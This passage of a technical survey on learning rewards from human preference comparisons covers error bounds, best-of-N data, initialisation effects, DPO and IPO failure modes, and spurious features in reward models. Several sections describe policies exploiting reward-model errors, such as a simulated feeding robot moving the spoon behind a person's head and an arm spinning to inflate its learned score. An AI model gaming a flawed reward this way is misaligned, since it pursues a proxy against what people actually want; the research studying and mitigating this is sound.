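Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r^*$ is the true one. $\mathfrak{R}$ measures how flexible the class of reward models is, based on how well it could fit random labels, and $c$ and $M$ depend on the largest score allowed. The bound also covers neural networks, but it is weaker than the one for linear rewards. The bound on the squared error falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the typical error can take 16 times as many comparisons, instead of four times as many for linear rewards.

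Whether an error reverses a preference depends on the margin, which is the true score gap $\Delta_{r^*}$ between two items. An error of 1 cannot reverse a margin of 2, but it can reverse a margin of 0.5. Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. For any threshold $k$,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \Pr_Q\big(|\Delta_{r^*}| \ge k\big) - \frac{\text{average squared error on } Q}{k^2}$$

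Suppose the average squared error is 0.1 and 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1. The bound then guarantees 80% accuracy. If all the margins were half as large and the error stayed the same, it would guarantee only 50%, which is no better than guessing.

To test this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets, using features from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, which a strong reward model had relabelled.

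| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Their low connectivity could explain why they did worse than SHP despite their larger margins. However, this comparison covers only four datasets, which also differ in who labelled them and by what standard. The connectivity values are so small that the bound multiplies the error by between 660 and nearly 12,000, so it cannot predict the accuracy of any one model, but it is more useful for comparing datasets before training. In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

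### Pairs built from the best of N answers

Developers often build preference data by generating N answers to a prompt and pairing the best with one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger N increases the margins but reduces connectivity.

They start with a simplified case, where the rejected answer is an independent sample from the same language model. If $F(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that are no better than $y$, and no single answer is very common, the learned score gap between two answers is approximately

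$$(N-1)\,\ln\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

For answers at the 90th and 60th percentiles, the gap is 0.4 when N = 2 and 6.1 when N = 16. The order is right in both cases, but the gap depends only on where the answers rank among the model's outputs. A trivial improvement and a vital one therefore have the same gap if they span the same percentiles.

The drawback of a large N is that the best answers appear in almost every pair, so the data contain few comparisons between mediocre ones. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) proves a related limit for people who pick one winner from three or more options. In the worst case, the number of picks needed to learn the full ranking grows in inverse proportion to the win probability of the least-picked option, so the place of an option that almost never wins becomes practically impossible to learn.

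When labels are scarce, the benefit of wider margins can outweigh the loss of connectivity. In an experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 labelled pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, although the language model had to generate twice as many answers. In a synthetic test, larger N helped with small samples, but N = 2 did at least as well from 8,192 pairs onwards and beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points at 131,072 pairs. The UltraFeedback experiment showed no such reversal.

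These savings are measured in labelled pairs, and a reward model picked the winners. A person finding the best of N in a knockout tournament would need N − 1 pairwise comparisons, not the roughly $\log_2 N$ that Pukdee and colleagues give, which is the number of rounds. A batch of 16 would take 15 comparisons, so 2,048 such pairs would take 30,720 human comparisons. A large N therefore saves human effort only when people can spot the winner at a glance, as they sometimes can with images.

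The quality of the generated answers also affects accuracy. The margin between two answers grows when more of the model's outputs fall between them in quality. On a safety dataset, Pukdee and colleagues improved accuracy by including more low-scoring answers, which helped the reward model separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. Including more high-scoring answers reduced accuracy substantially.

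### Labels from people who miss the difference

When most people overlook an important flaw, each label reveals less about the reward, and Xing calculated how many more labels that costs. If the true score gap is either $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ and people's attention to it is $\beta$, then telling which answer is better with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ requires

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

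The minimum number of labels depends on attention and the gap only through their product, so a large flaw that people barely notice can take as many labels to detect as a tiny one they examine carefully. With a gap of 1, full attention ($\beta = 1$) and a 5% error probability, the minimum is four labels. If attention drops to 0.1, people choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time and the minimum rises to about 325. Singling out one of 1,000 candidate rewards from such answers would take at least 5,500 labels, compared with 63 at full attention. With no attention, the labels are random and no number of them is enough.

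Because attention is squared in the formula, doubling it cuts the number of labels needed to about a quarter. If giving people twice as long to judge each pair doubled their attention, the same accuracy would take about half the working hours. Xing did not measure how attention responds to time or to better tools, so it is unknown whether this saving is achievable. The formula also assumes that $\beta$ is known.

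### Why a small average error is not enough

These bounds all depend on assumptions about the reward model. The linear bound assumes fixed features, but developers often train the whole network. If no reward in the class matches people's choices, some error remains however many labels there are. Pukdee and colleagues showed this by training a small network on simulated labels that either followed the Bradley-Terry model or contained circular preferences. Increasing the number of labels from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in predicted choice probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the Bradley-Terry case, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the circular case.

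Even with the Bradley-Terry labels, the typical score error fell only from 0.24 to 0.10, whereas a square-root law would have cut it by a factor of 32. Imperfect training may explain some of the gap, since the network always trained for 200 passes. The bounds also contain unknown constants, so they could not have predicted the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for language reward models.

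Another assumption is that the items to be scored come from a fixed distribution. Optimisation violates this assumption because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highest. Connectivity to the original test pairs can be high while connectivity to the new policy's outputs is close to zero, and developers cannot measure the latter until they have trained the policy.

A low average error can also hide rare, large errors that a policy can exploit. Suppose a reward model scores 9,999 answers perfectly and gives one bad answer 10 points too many. Its root-mean-square error over the 10,000 answers is only 0.1. But if the true scores differ by less than 10, a policy that picks the answer with the highest score from the reward model will always pick the bad one.

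Zhu and colleagues proved that something similar can happen with a linear reward and only four actions. In their example, a policy that takes the action with the highest fitted score falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. The bound on the weights still holds because it covers only the average error on compared pairs. With pessimistic estimation, which lowers the scores of actions that the data cover poorly, the shortfall in the same example shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

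## Which of the fitting rewards training selects

When many rewards fit the comparisons equally well, training still ends with just one. Which one depends partly on the scores the reward model gave before it saw any comparisons and partly on how long training continues, neither of which is related to what the person wants.

### The starting point

A neural network starts with random weights, which a program generates from a number called the random seed. A reward model therefore gives every behaviour a score before training, and training changes only the scores that the comparisons affect.

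Gradient descent trains the delivery robot's linear reward by adding multiples of the feature differences to its weights. If no clip contains a scratch, the scratch weight never changes, so a reward that starts at +0.3 per scratch will still give +0.3 per scratch after a million comparisons.

If one option in every comparison has as many extra scans as extra deliveries, each training step adds the same number to both weights, so the gap between them stays the same. Suppose training brings their sum to 2.5. If both weights start at zero, the robot ends up earning 1.25 for a delivery and 1.25 for a scan. If they start at −2 for a delivery and +2 for a scan, it ends up losing 0.75 for a delivery and earning 3.25 for a scan. Both rewards predict the same answer to every comparison.

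In a neural network, a comparison of two clips also changes the scores of other clips, but the starting scores still matter. Verma and Kambhampati attributed part of the problem of degenerate solutions to "patchy" starting rewards. Standard initialisation methods spread a network's weights evenly, but the resulting rewards are uneven. In a 15 by 15 grid world, an untrained reward model already gave some squares higher rewards than the squares around them.

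These peaks can do harm before anyone answers a question. The agent starts by seeking them out, so they influence which clips people see, and many early queries show two almost identical clips. On a smaller 7-by-7 grid, the agent did much better with a seed that happened to put high rewards near the goal than with one that put them elsewhere.

The proposed remedy is to make the rewards uniform first. The agent explores for 15 episodes without feedback, and the program then trains the reward model to output 0.4 for every state the agent visited. This happens once and takes none of the person's time. Learning then continues as usual with PEBBLE, a standard algorithm for learning from comparisons.

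In both grids, the agent started at the top left and had to reach the bottom right. A script answered the queries without mistakes, using the true reward, which was minus the distance to the goal. On the small grid, Verma and Kambhampati compared their method with four ways of setting the initial weights: all zeros, all ones, and two standard random methods (Xavier and orthonormal). The flattened reward model led to higher true reward than all four, averaged over three runs. Its results also varied less between runs than those of every method except all zeros, which performed poorly every time. On the larger grid, the flattened model beat Kaiming initialisation, another standard random method.

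Two of these baselines had little chance of doing well. If all the weights start at zero, only the constant added to the output receives a gradient. That constant raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the network learns nothing. If all the weights start at one, the units in each layer are identical and receive identical updates, so a wide network can do no more than a very narrow one.

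Three runs are also too few to measure variability. Even if the results follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to six times it. The experiments changed only the initialisation and not the number of queries, so they do not test the researchers' claim that fewer queries allow more degenerate solutions. They also do not distinguish whether flat rewards improve early exploration, the choice among rewards that fit the answers, or both. Flattening leaves the network's internal weights random, and those weights determine how the model generalises from one comparison to other clips. The work shows that a bad initialisation can spoil learning on a small grid, but it is weak evidence that flattening fixes the problem.

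### Seeds and base models in larger systems

Later experiments with language models confirm that the starting point matters, although none tested flattening. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size.

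On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest models were right 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models from different copies each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models' preferences did overlap considerably. The disagreement doesn't show that either choice was bad, since several answers may have been about equally good. But reward models from other copies gave the winning answers clearly lower scores than the model that picked them did. Models from the same copy scored those answers higher than models from other copies did, which suggests that they had inherited some of the same errors.

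As Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy on one of the reward models, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Larger models did not eliminate this disagreement.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found a similar spread without changing the base model. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for a correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. This example probably exaggerates the problem, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect comparisons between answers to that prompt. Ten models could therefore give an answer ten different scores while making the same prediction for every comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding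 a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Benchmark accuracy does not have this weakness, and the seed's effect on it depends on how hard the comparisons are. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the overall score on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a collection of test questions for reward models, varied by only about 0.011 across five seeds, but the score on subtle preferences varied by 0.072. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeats the cycle of reward learning and policy training several times. Certain seeds led to strong overoptimisation, and restarting the policy from a different point between rounds did not fix it.

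The choice of base model has a more systematic effect than the seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships.

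With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed during the first 4,000 training steps and then stayed roughly constant. Largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many did not bring reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen into line with the other two. Neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer, and ordinary preference data probably contain little that bears on the question. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model keeps its initial preference where the comparisons provide almost no evidence. *RewardBench 2* also reports that reward models score text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even when the training data are the same.

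### Why the scores keep growing

The starting point affects which behaviours a fitted reward ranks highest. The length of training affects how large the scores become. Suppose a reward ranks every training pair correctly, with positive score gaps $g_1, \dots, g_n$. Multiplying all its scores by $c$ changes the average loss to

$$L(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-c\,g_i}\right)$$

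Every term in the loss falls as $c$ grows. For the delivery robot's four answers, multiplying the weights of 2.5 and 1 by ten cuts the average loss from 0.34 to 0.0034, and multiplying them by a hundred brings it almost to zero. The loss keeps falling but never reaches zero, so no finite set of weights is the best fit.

Statisticians have known about this problem in the Bradley-Terry model for decades. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) gives a condition that Ford proved in 1957 for when each item has its own score. The condition uses a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. A unique, finite best fit exists only if we can follow the arrows from any item to any other. If one item has never lost, no arrow leads to it, and its fitted score is infinite, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) also explains.

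A person whose answers are perfectly consistent can never satisfy Ford's condition, because it requires a chain of wins that returns to its starting point, which only contradictory answers or cyclic preferences can produce. Mistakes help keep the scores finite. In mixed cases, some gaps between scores are finite and others are infinite. According to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, the fit then assigns a probability of exactly 1 to some results and less than 1 to others.

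Scarce labels make this problem almost unavoidable for large reward models. If a linear reward has at least as many features as there are comparisons, and the feature differences are linearly independent, then for any set of answers, even random ones, some weights fit perfectly. The last layer of a language model often has thousands of features, so with only a few hundred comparisons the best-fitting weights will normally be infinite.

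In practice, training stops long before the scores become infinite. For a single pair that starts with equal scores, reaching a gap of 10 takes about 145 times as many small gradient steps as reaching a gap of 5, so the final gap depends largely on the learning rate and the number of steps. The best policy under a KL penalty depends on $r/\beta$, the score divided by the KL coefficient, so doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$. Training the reward model for longer therefore weakens the KL penalty even if $\beta$ stays the same.

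Training can also favour one direction among those that fit. With a linear reward and plain gradient descent, the weights grow without limit, but their direction slowly approaches the one with the widest margin, which makes the smallest score gap in the data as large as possible for weights of a given length. For the person's four answers in the delivery robot example, a parcel is worth exactly 2.5 minutes in that direction, although any value between two and three would fit.

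### Why a few labels look certain

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this with a score gap of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. But if only one person judges the pair, the data show A winning either 100% of the time or 0% of the time. If three people judge it, they all agree with probability

$$0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 0.52$$

| People who judge the pair | All agree | All agree on the less popular answer |
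|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 52% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 11% | almost never |

When all annotators agree on a pair, the reward gap that best fits that pair alone is infinite, even though the true gap is 1.39. With one label per pair, which is common in practice, every preference looks certain, but one in five favours the wrong option.

A neural reward model partly corrects for this by learning from similar pairs. If it is trained on a hundred pairs that differ in the same way and 80 of the labels favour one side, it can learn a gap close to 1.39. With few comparisons, the data may contain no similar pair with the opposite label. A large enough network trained for long enough can also memorise each label separately, including the wrong ones.

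### When the policy learns from the labels directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. Rearranged so that the reward stands alone on the left, that formula becomes

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]$$

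The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward: an answer that has become more likely than it was at the start has a high score. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, $c(x)$ cancels. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, we can write

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

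The quantity $h$ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. If every label for the pair favours $y_w$, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows. The probability of $y_w$ can't exceed 1, so $h$ can grow without bound only if the probability of $y_l$ approaches zero.

This holds for every positive $\beta$, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. A larger $\beta$ should keep the policy closer to its starting point, but it cannot here because an infinite reward divided by any finite number is still infinite. If people prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, a small dataset can easily show them always preferring it, and DPO would then drive the rejected answer's probability to zero.

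Standard RLHF aims for the same policy, so in theory it has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is milder in practice because the reward model stays underfitted. If reward-model training stops at a gap of 3, the second stage uses that finite gap and the KL penalty works as intended. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

To check this, the researchers ran DPO on three answers, with one comparison for each pair. Answer A beat B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, the policy always chose A, whatever the KL coefficient. In another test, an answer that had never won a comparison ended up with a probability of zero. Such answers are likely to be common in real datasets, where most answers appear only once and about half of them lose.

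### A finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to the log-odds of winning, which are the score gap in the Bradley-Terry model. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising the chance of winning from 98% to 99% increases them by about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. They replaced the log-odds with the win probability itself, which can't exceed 1, and called the method identity preference optimisation (IPO).

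Suppose there are two answers and A always wins. Against an opponent drawn at random from the two, A wins 75% of the time, counting a draw against itself as half a win, and B wins 25% of the time. The difference is one half. IPO divides it by the KL coefficient to get a target for $h$, and it penalises deviations from that target in either direction:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

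The target is finite even if people always agree, and it shrinks as $\beta$ grows. In the table's example, the starting policy gives two answers equally often and 80% of people prefer A, but the dataset contains only one label, which favours A. Each entry is the probability that the fully trained policy gives A.

| $\beta$ | True preference known | DPO | Reward model stopped at a gap of 3 | IPO |
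|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 100% | over 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 95% | 62% |
| 10 | 53% | 100% | 57% | 51% |

Only DPO is unaffected by the coefficient $\beta$. A single label cannot distinguish an 80% preference from a 100% one, so IPO does not recover the true preference either, but it limits how much the policy can change in response. In the three-answer experiment, IPO's policy stayed close to the starting policy when $\beta$ was large. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four answers and left language models to later work.

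### Probability can move to answers nobody compared

Both losses depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls this ratio but not the probability of each answer. If both probabilities fall by the same factor, the loss stays the same.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in an appendix with three answers, all equally likely at the start, of which people compare only the first two. With $\beta = 1$ and a unanimous preference, a policy with probabilities of 62%, 38% and 0% minimises the IPO loss. So does one with 0.62%, 0.38% and 99%, which nearly always gives an answer that nobody has judged. A KL penalty over all three answers would discourage such a shift, but the IPO loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities.

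The solution that training finds depends on how the answers share parameters. If each answer has its own parameter, gradient descent raises the first answer's parameter, lowers the second's and does not change the third's. The third answer then ends up with about 33%, almost exactly what it had at the start. A language model's answers share words and network weights, so training cannot adjust them this independently.

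Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to DPO in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assumed that no answer appears in more than one comparison and that the policy can set each probability freely. Then a policy minimises the DPO loss if it gives every rejected answer a probability of zero and every preferred answer any probability above zero. A preferred answer could therefore have a probability of one in a million, with nearly all the remaining probability going to text outside the dataset. The KL coefficient affects how quickly training approaches such a policy but does not rule it out.

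They also showed how the shift can happen in a simple language model that picks each word independently. DPO moves this model's probability towards texts that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one. Suppose people prefer "the soup is hot" to "the soup is cold", and the model knows only these five words. The words "the", "soup" and "is" occur equally often in both sentences, so training raises the probability of "hot" and lowers that of "cold". By the time the preferred sentence is about 400 times as likely as the rejected one, its probability has dropped from 0.16% to 0.007%, and the model writes "hot hot hot hot" 57% of the time.

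Real language models choose each word in context, so they don't necessarily fail this way. But Fisch and colleagues cite experiments in which DPO made preferred answers less likely, and their theory explains why the loss permits it. The effect should be strongest when the two answers are nearly identical, because the comparison then does nothing to raise the probability of most words in the preferred answer.

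### Putting the reward model back

Fisch and colleagues' remedy brings back an explicit reward model but avoids reinforcement learning. They first train the reward model on the comparisons. They then train the policy so that its implied reward gaps match the reward model's gaps:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = \Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

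A real reward model gives finite scores, so the policy has a finite target for every pair. IPO is the special case in which the target comes directly from the label, whereas a reward model can give a small score gap to a close decision and a large gap to an obvious one. The pairs need no human labels at this stage, so developers can use as many as they like. If the pairs are varied enough, the loss has the same solution as ordinary RLHF, but using only the original pairs leaves unseen answers unconstrained.

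In one version, the researchers used several reward models and added a penalty for making the starting policy's answers too unlikely. They tested the methods on summaries, with a separate reward model standing in for people. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, and the researchers varied how often the preferred summary was the longer one. When the longer summary was preferred in half the comparisons or fewer, all the methods that distilled a reward model beat DPO and IPO. This was the harder case because the separate reward model tended to score longer summaries higher.

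Without such an artificial bias, the gains were small. On a dataset of helpful conversations, an AI judge preferred the new policy to the starting one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In a direct comparison, the new method won 49.7% of the time and DPO 46.9%. DPO also improved on the starting policy in every summary test. Those runs went through the data only about five times, and the researchers used a validation set to choose when to stop and the value of $\beta$. Careful stopping seems to keep DPO away from its worst solutions, even though they minimise its loss. A newer variant, *DPO-PRO*, keeps DPO's simplicity and adds a penalty for overconfidence when the preference signal is weak.

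### One lucky label

An answer that appears only once can do damage out of proportion to its share of the data. Suppose people have compared answers A and B thousands of times, and A won 60% of the comparisons. A third answer, C, is worse than both, with a true score 1 point below A's, and appears in only one comparison, against A. The person making that comparison has a 27% chance of picking C.

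If that happens, C has never lost, so its best-fitting score is infinite. A policy trained with either DPO or RLHF on a fully fitted reward model would then always give answer C. Neither a stronger KL penalty nor any number of further comparisons of A with B would prevent this.

A larger dataset doesn't necessarily make this unlikely, since it tends to include more rare answers. If C appears on average once in a dataset of $N$ comparisons, the probability that it appears exactly once is about 37%, whether $N$ is a hundred or a million. Multiplying by C's 27% chance of winning gives a 10% chance that C appears once and wins. A dataset with many such rare answers will probably contain some that won their only comparison by luck. Conversely, an excellent answer that loses its only comparison gets a score of minus infinity, and the policy never gives it.

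IPO reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. Its target depends on the share of comparisons an answer wins, not their number, so one win out of one counts the same as a hundred out of a hundred. In the example, C's single win sets a target of $0.5/\beta$ for its log-odds against A, while thousands of comparisons between A and B set a target of $0.1/\beta$ for A's log-odds against B. If the starting policy gives all three answers equally often, the trained policy gives C 46% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

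A remedy has to account for how much evidence supports each score. Stopping early does this to some extent, because a single label produces only one update per pass through the data. A penalty on large scores does it more directly. The earlier example used a penalty of 0.1 times the squared gap. If the loss is summed over labels and the penalty is added once, one label gives a gap of about 1.2, while a hundred unanimous labels give about 4.7.

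Banerjee and colleagues put the correction into the policy instead. They estimate the variance $\sigma^2$ of each score and make the KL penalty stronger where the variance is high. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\right)$$

Suppose C has an estimated score of 3 with a variance of 9, and A has a score of 1 with a variance of 0.25. An ordinary policy would favour C. In the new formula, C's score counts as 0.33 and A's as 4, so the policy strongly favours A.

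The researchers simulated a similar case with three answers, where the worst one had the most uncertain score. Over 1,000 simulated sets of scores, an ordinary policy did worse than random choice in 39% of cases, and the variance-aware policy in 0.15%. The simulation gave the variance-aware policy the correct variances, which a developer would not know. In tests with three language models, the researchers trained 80 policies with each method, and the true rewards of the variance-aware policies varied less. That doesn't mean they were better on average, since the rewards of policies that move less from their starting point will also vary less.

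For GPT-2, one of the three models, Banerjee and colleagues estimated the variance from the disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same comparisons. This disagreement can show differences due to random seeds, but it may not expose a lucky label, because all ten models are trained on that label and may all give C the highest score. Training each model on a different random sample of the comparisons would make the label's effect easier to detect, since about a third of the samples would leave it out.

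## Spurious features in reward models that predict well

Reward misidentification can arise when a reward model relies on a spurious feature, one that accompanies good behaviour in the data but isn't what the person wants. If the held-out comparisons contain the same correlation, the model predicts them well, and the mistake stays hidden until a policy optimises the reward.

### Accurate rewards, failing robots

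*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studied this failure in simulated robots. In the Reacher task, an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target. In the other two main tasks, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. The researchers picked tasks that exhibit the problem, so their results show how severe it can be but don't measure how common it is.

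They trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to produce behaviour to compare. A script then used the true reward to compare every pair of trajectories. Forty trajectories gave 780 comparisons, 120 gave 7,140 and 324 gave 52,326. A small neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and a standard algorithm trained a policy on the learned reward. Each cell below gives the reward model's accuracy on 1,770 test comparisons, followed by the policy's success rate, averaged over three runs.

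| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9%, 4% | 96.2%, 5% | 96.6%, 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89.1%, 6% | 96.0%, 44% | 97.6%, 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 86.9%, 0% | 91.8%, 0.3% | 92.8%, 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning successfully optimised the learned reward. In all three tasks with the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward. For Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward had a learned reward of 45.0 and a true reward of −42.7, compared with 3.4 and −5.6 for the policy trained on the true reward.

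### How the spoon ends up behind the head

The true reward for feeding includes the term $-|d|$, which penalises distance between the spoon and the mouth. Here $d$ is the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. Almost every trajectory approaches from the front, where $-|d| = d$.

| Spoon position | Score from absolute distance | Score from signed distance |
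|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| at the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

A reward model that learns the signed distance gets every comparison among the first three rows right. A policy that optimises this model moves the spoon to the mouth, then past it and behind the person's head. Tien and colleagues confirmed this by calculating how the learned score changes with each input, and found that it kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth, when it should have started to fall.

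Unlike features that always move together, a comparison can tell signed and absolute distance apart, but only if one clip stops at the mouth and the other goes past it. If only 1% of pairs are like this, a reward that misranks all of them can still be 99% accurate. The test set came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training set, so such pairs were rare there too.

In Reacher, the arm learned to fold up and spin. Speed correlated slightly and positively with true reward in the data, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. This weight hardly mattered at the speeds in the training clips, but the policy then reached much higher speeds, where it produced a large reward. The same reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach when the clips resembled its training data. In the itch-scratching task, the reward model gave too much weight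 to two joints of the robot's arm, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

### Extra inputs, bigger networks and wrong labels

Eight of Reacher's 13 inputs, including joint angles and speeds, have no effect on the true reward. Removing these distractors improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. In feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the reward needs the spoon's position relative to the mouth. A list of relevant features therefore isn't enough if the model can combine them wrongly.

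Leaving out a relevant feature also causes failures. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward without that information succeeded 99% of the time. With the food visible, the learned reward led to 97% success in this experiment, compared with 60% in the main one, so the results apparently vary considerably between runs or settings.

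Larger reward networks steadily improved performance only in the feeding task with 52,326 comparisons. In Reacher, performance rose at first as the network grew, then fell below that of the smallest network. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, a metric that ignores differences such as potential shaping. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training behaviour (0.21 against 0.23) but further from it on the optimised policy's behaviour (0.71 against 0.60).

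Two other simulated users also led to reward models with test accuracy at least as high as a perfect user's, but to much worse policies. One followed the Bradley-Terry model and gave the wrong answer in fewer than 3% of comparisons. The other answered perfectly but skipped pairs in which both clips were bad. Skipping these pairs removes information about which failures are worse, which may matter once a policy leaves familiar behaviour. Even among good reward models, some with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5% that were trained on less data.

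### When more comparisons help

The largest dataset has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many trajectories (324 compared with 40). If the labels contain no mistakes, most of them can be inferred from the others. A full ranking of 324 trajectories contains at most about 2,240 bits of information, compared with 159 bits for 40 trajectories. The largest dataset therefore supplied only 14 times as much information as the smallest, all of it about the same kind of behaviour.

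More data still helped in some tasks. Feeding success rose from 6% to 60%, probably because a larger set of random movements includes more that carry the spoon past the mouth. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal must run and the true reward depends mainly on its forward speed, the learned reward was wrong with 780 comparisons but roughly right with 7,140 or more. In itch scratching, where the true reward depends on a combination of contact, force and movement, success stayed close to zero even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

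So new comparisons need to separate the spurious feature from the real one. Comparing examples of the current policy's own behaviour should do this, because training pushes the policy towards behaviour that the learned reward overrates. Tien and colleagues tried a version of this, with 50 rounds of new comparisons and brief retraining, but the policies remained poor even though test error stayed low.

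Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, looked for better comparisons within a fixed collection of trajectories. They built six small grid-world tasks with deliberate spurious correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, the water is calm there, so a reward for calm water seems correct, even though the water would calm wherever the agent stopped. In the other three, the position or colour of the target is predictable in 90% of training environments but not in testing.

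Their method, IMPEC, keeps all the trajectories it has asked about in one ranked list. The reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. IMPEC picks the trajectory whose place in the ranking should most reduce uncertainty about the weights, then uses the person's answers to find that place by binary search. Placing a new trajectory in a list of 63 takes six answers and yields 63 labelled pairs.

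| Task | Standard method | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Water, empty room | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Water, moving obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Water, lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Usual goal position, lava | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
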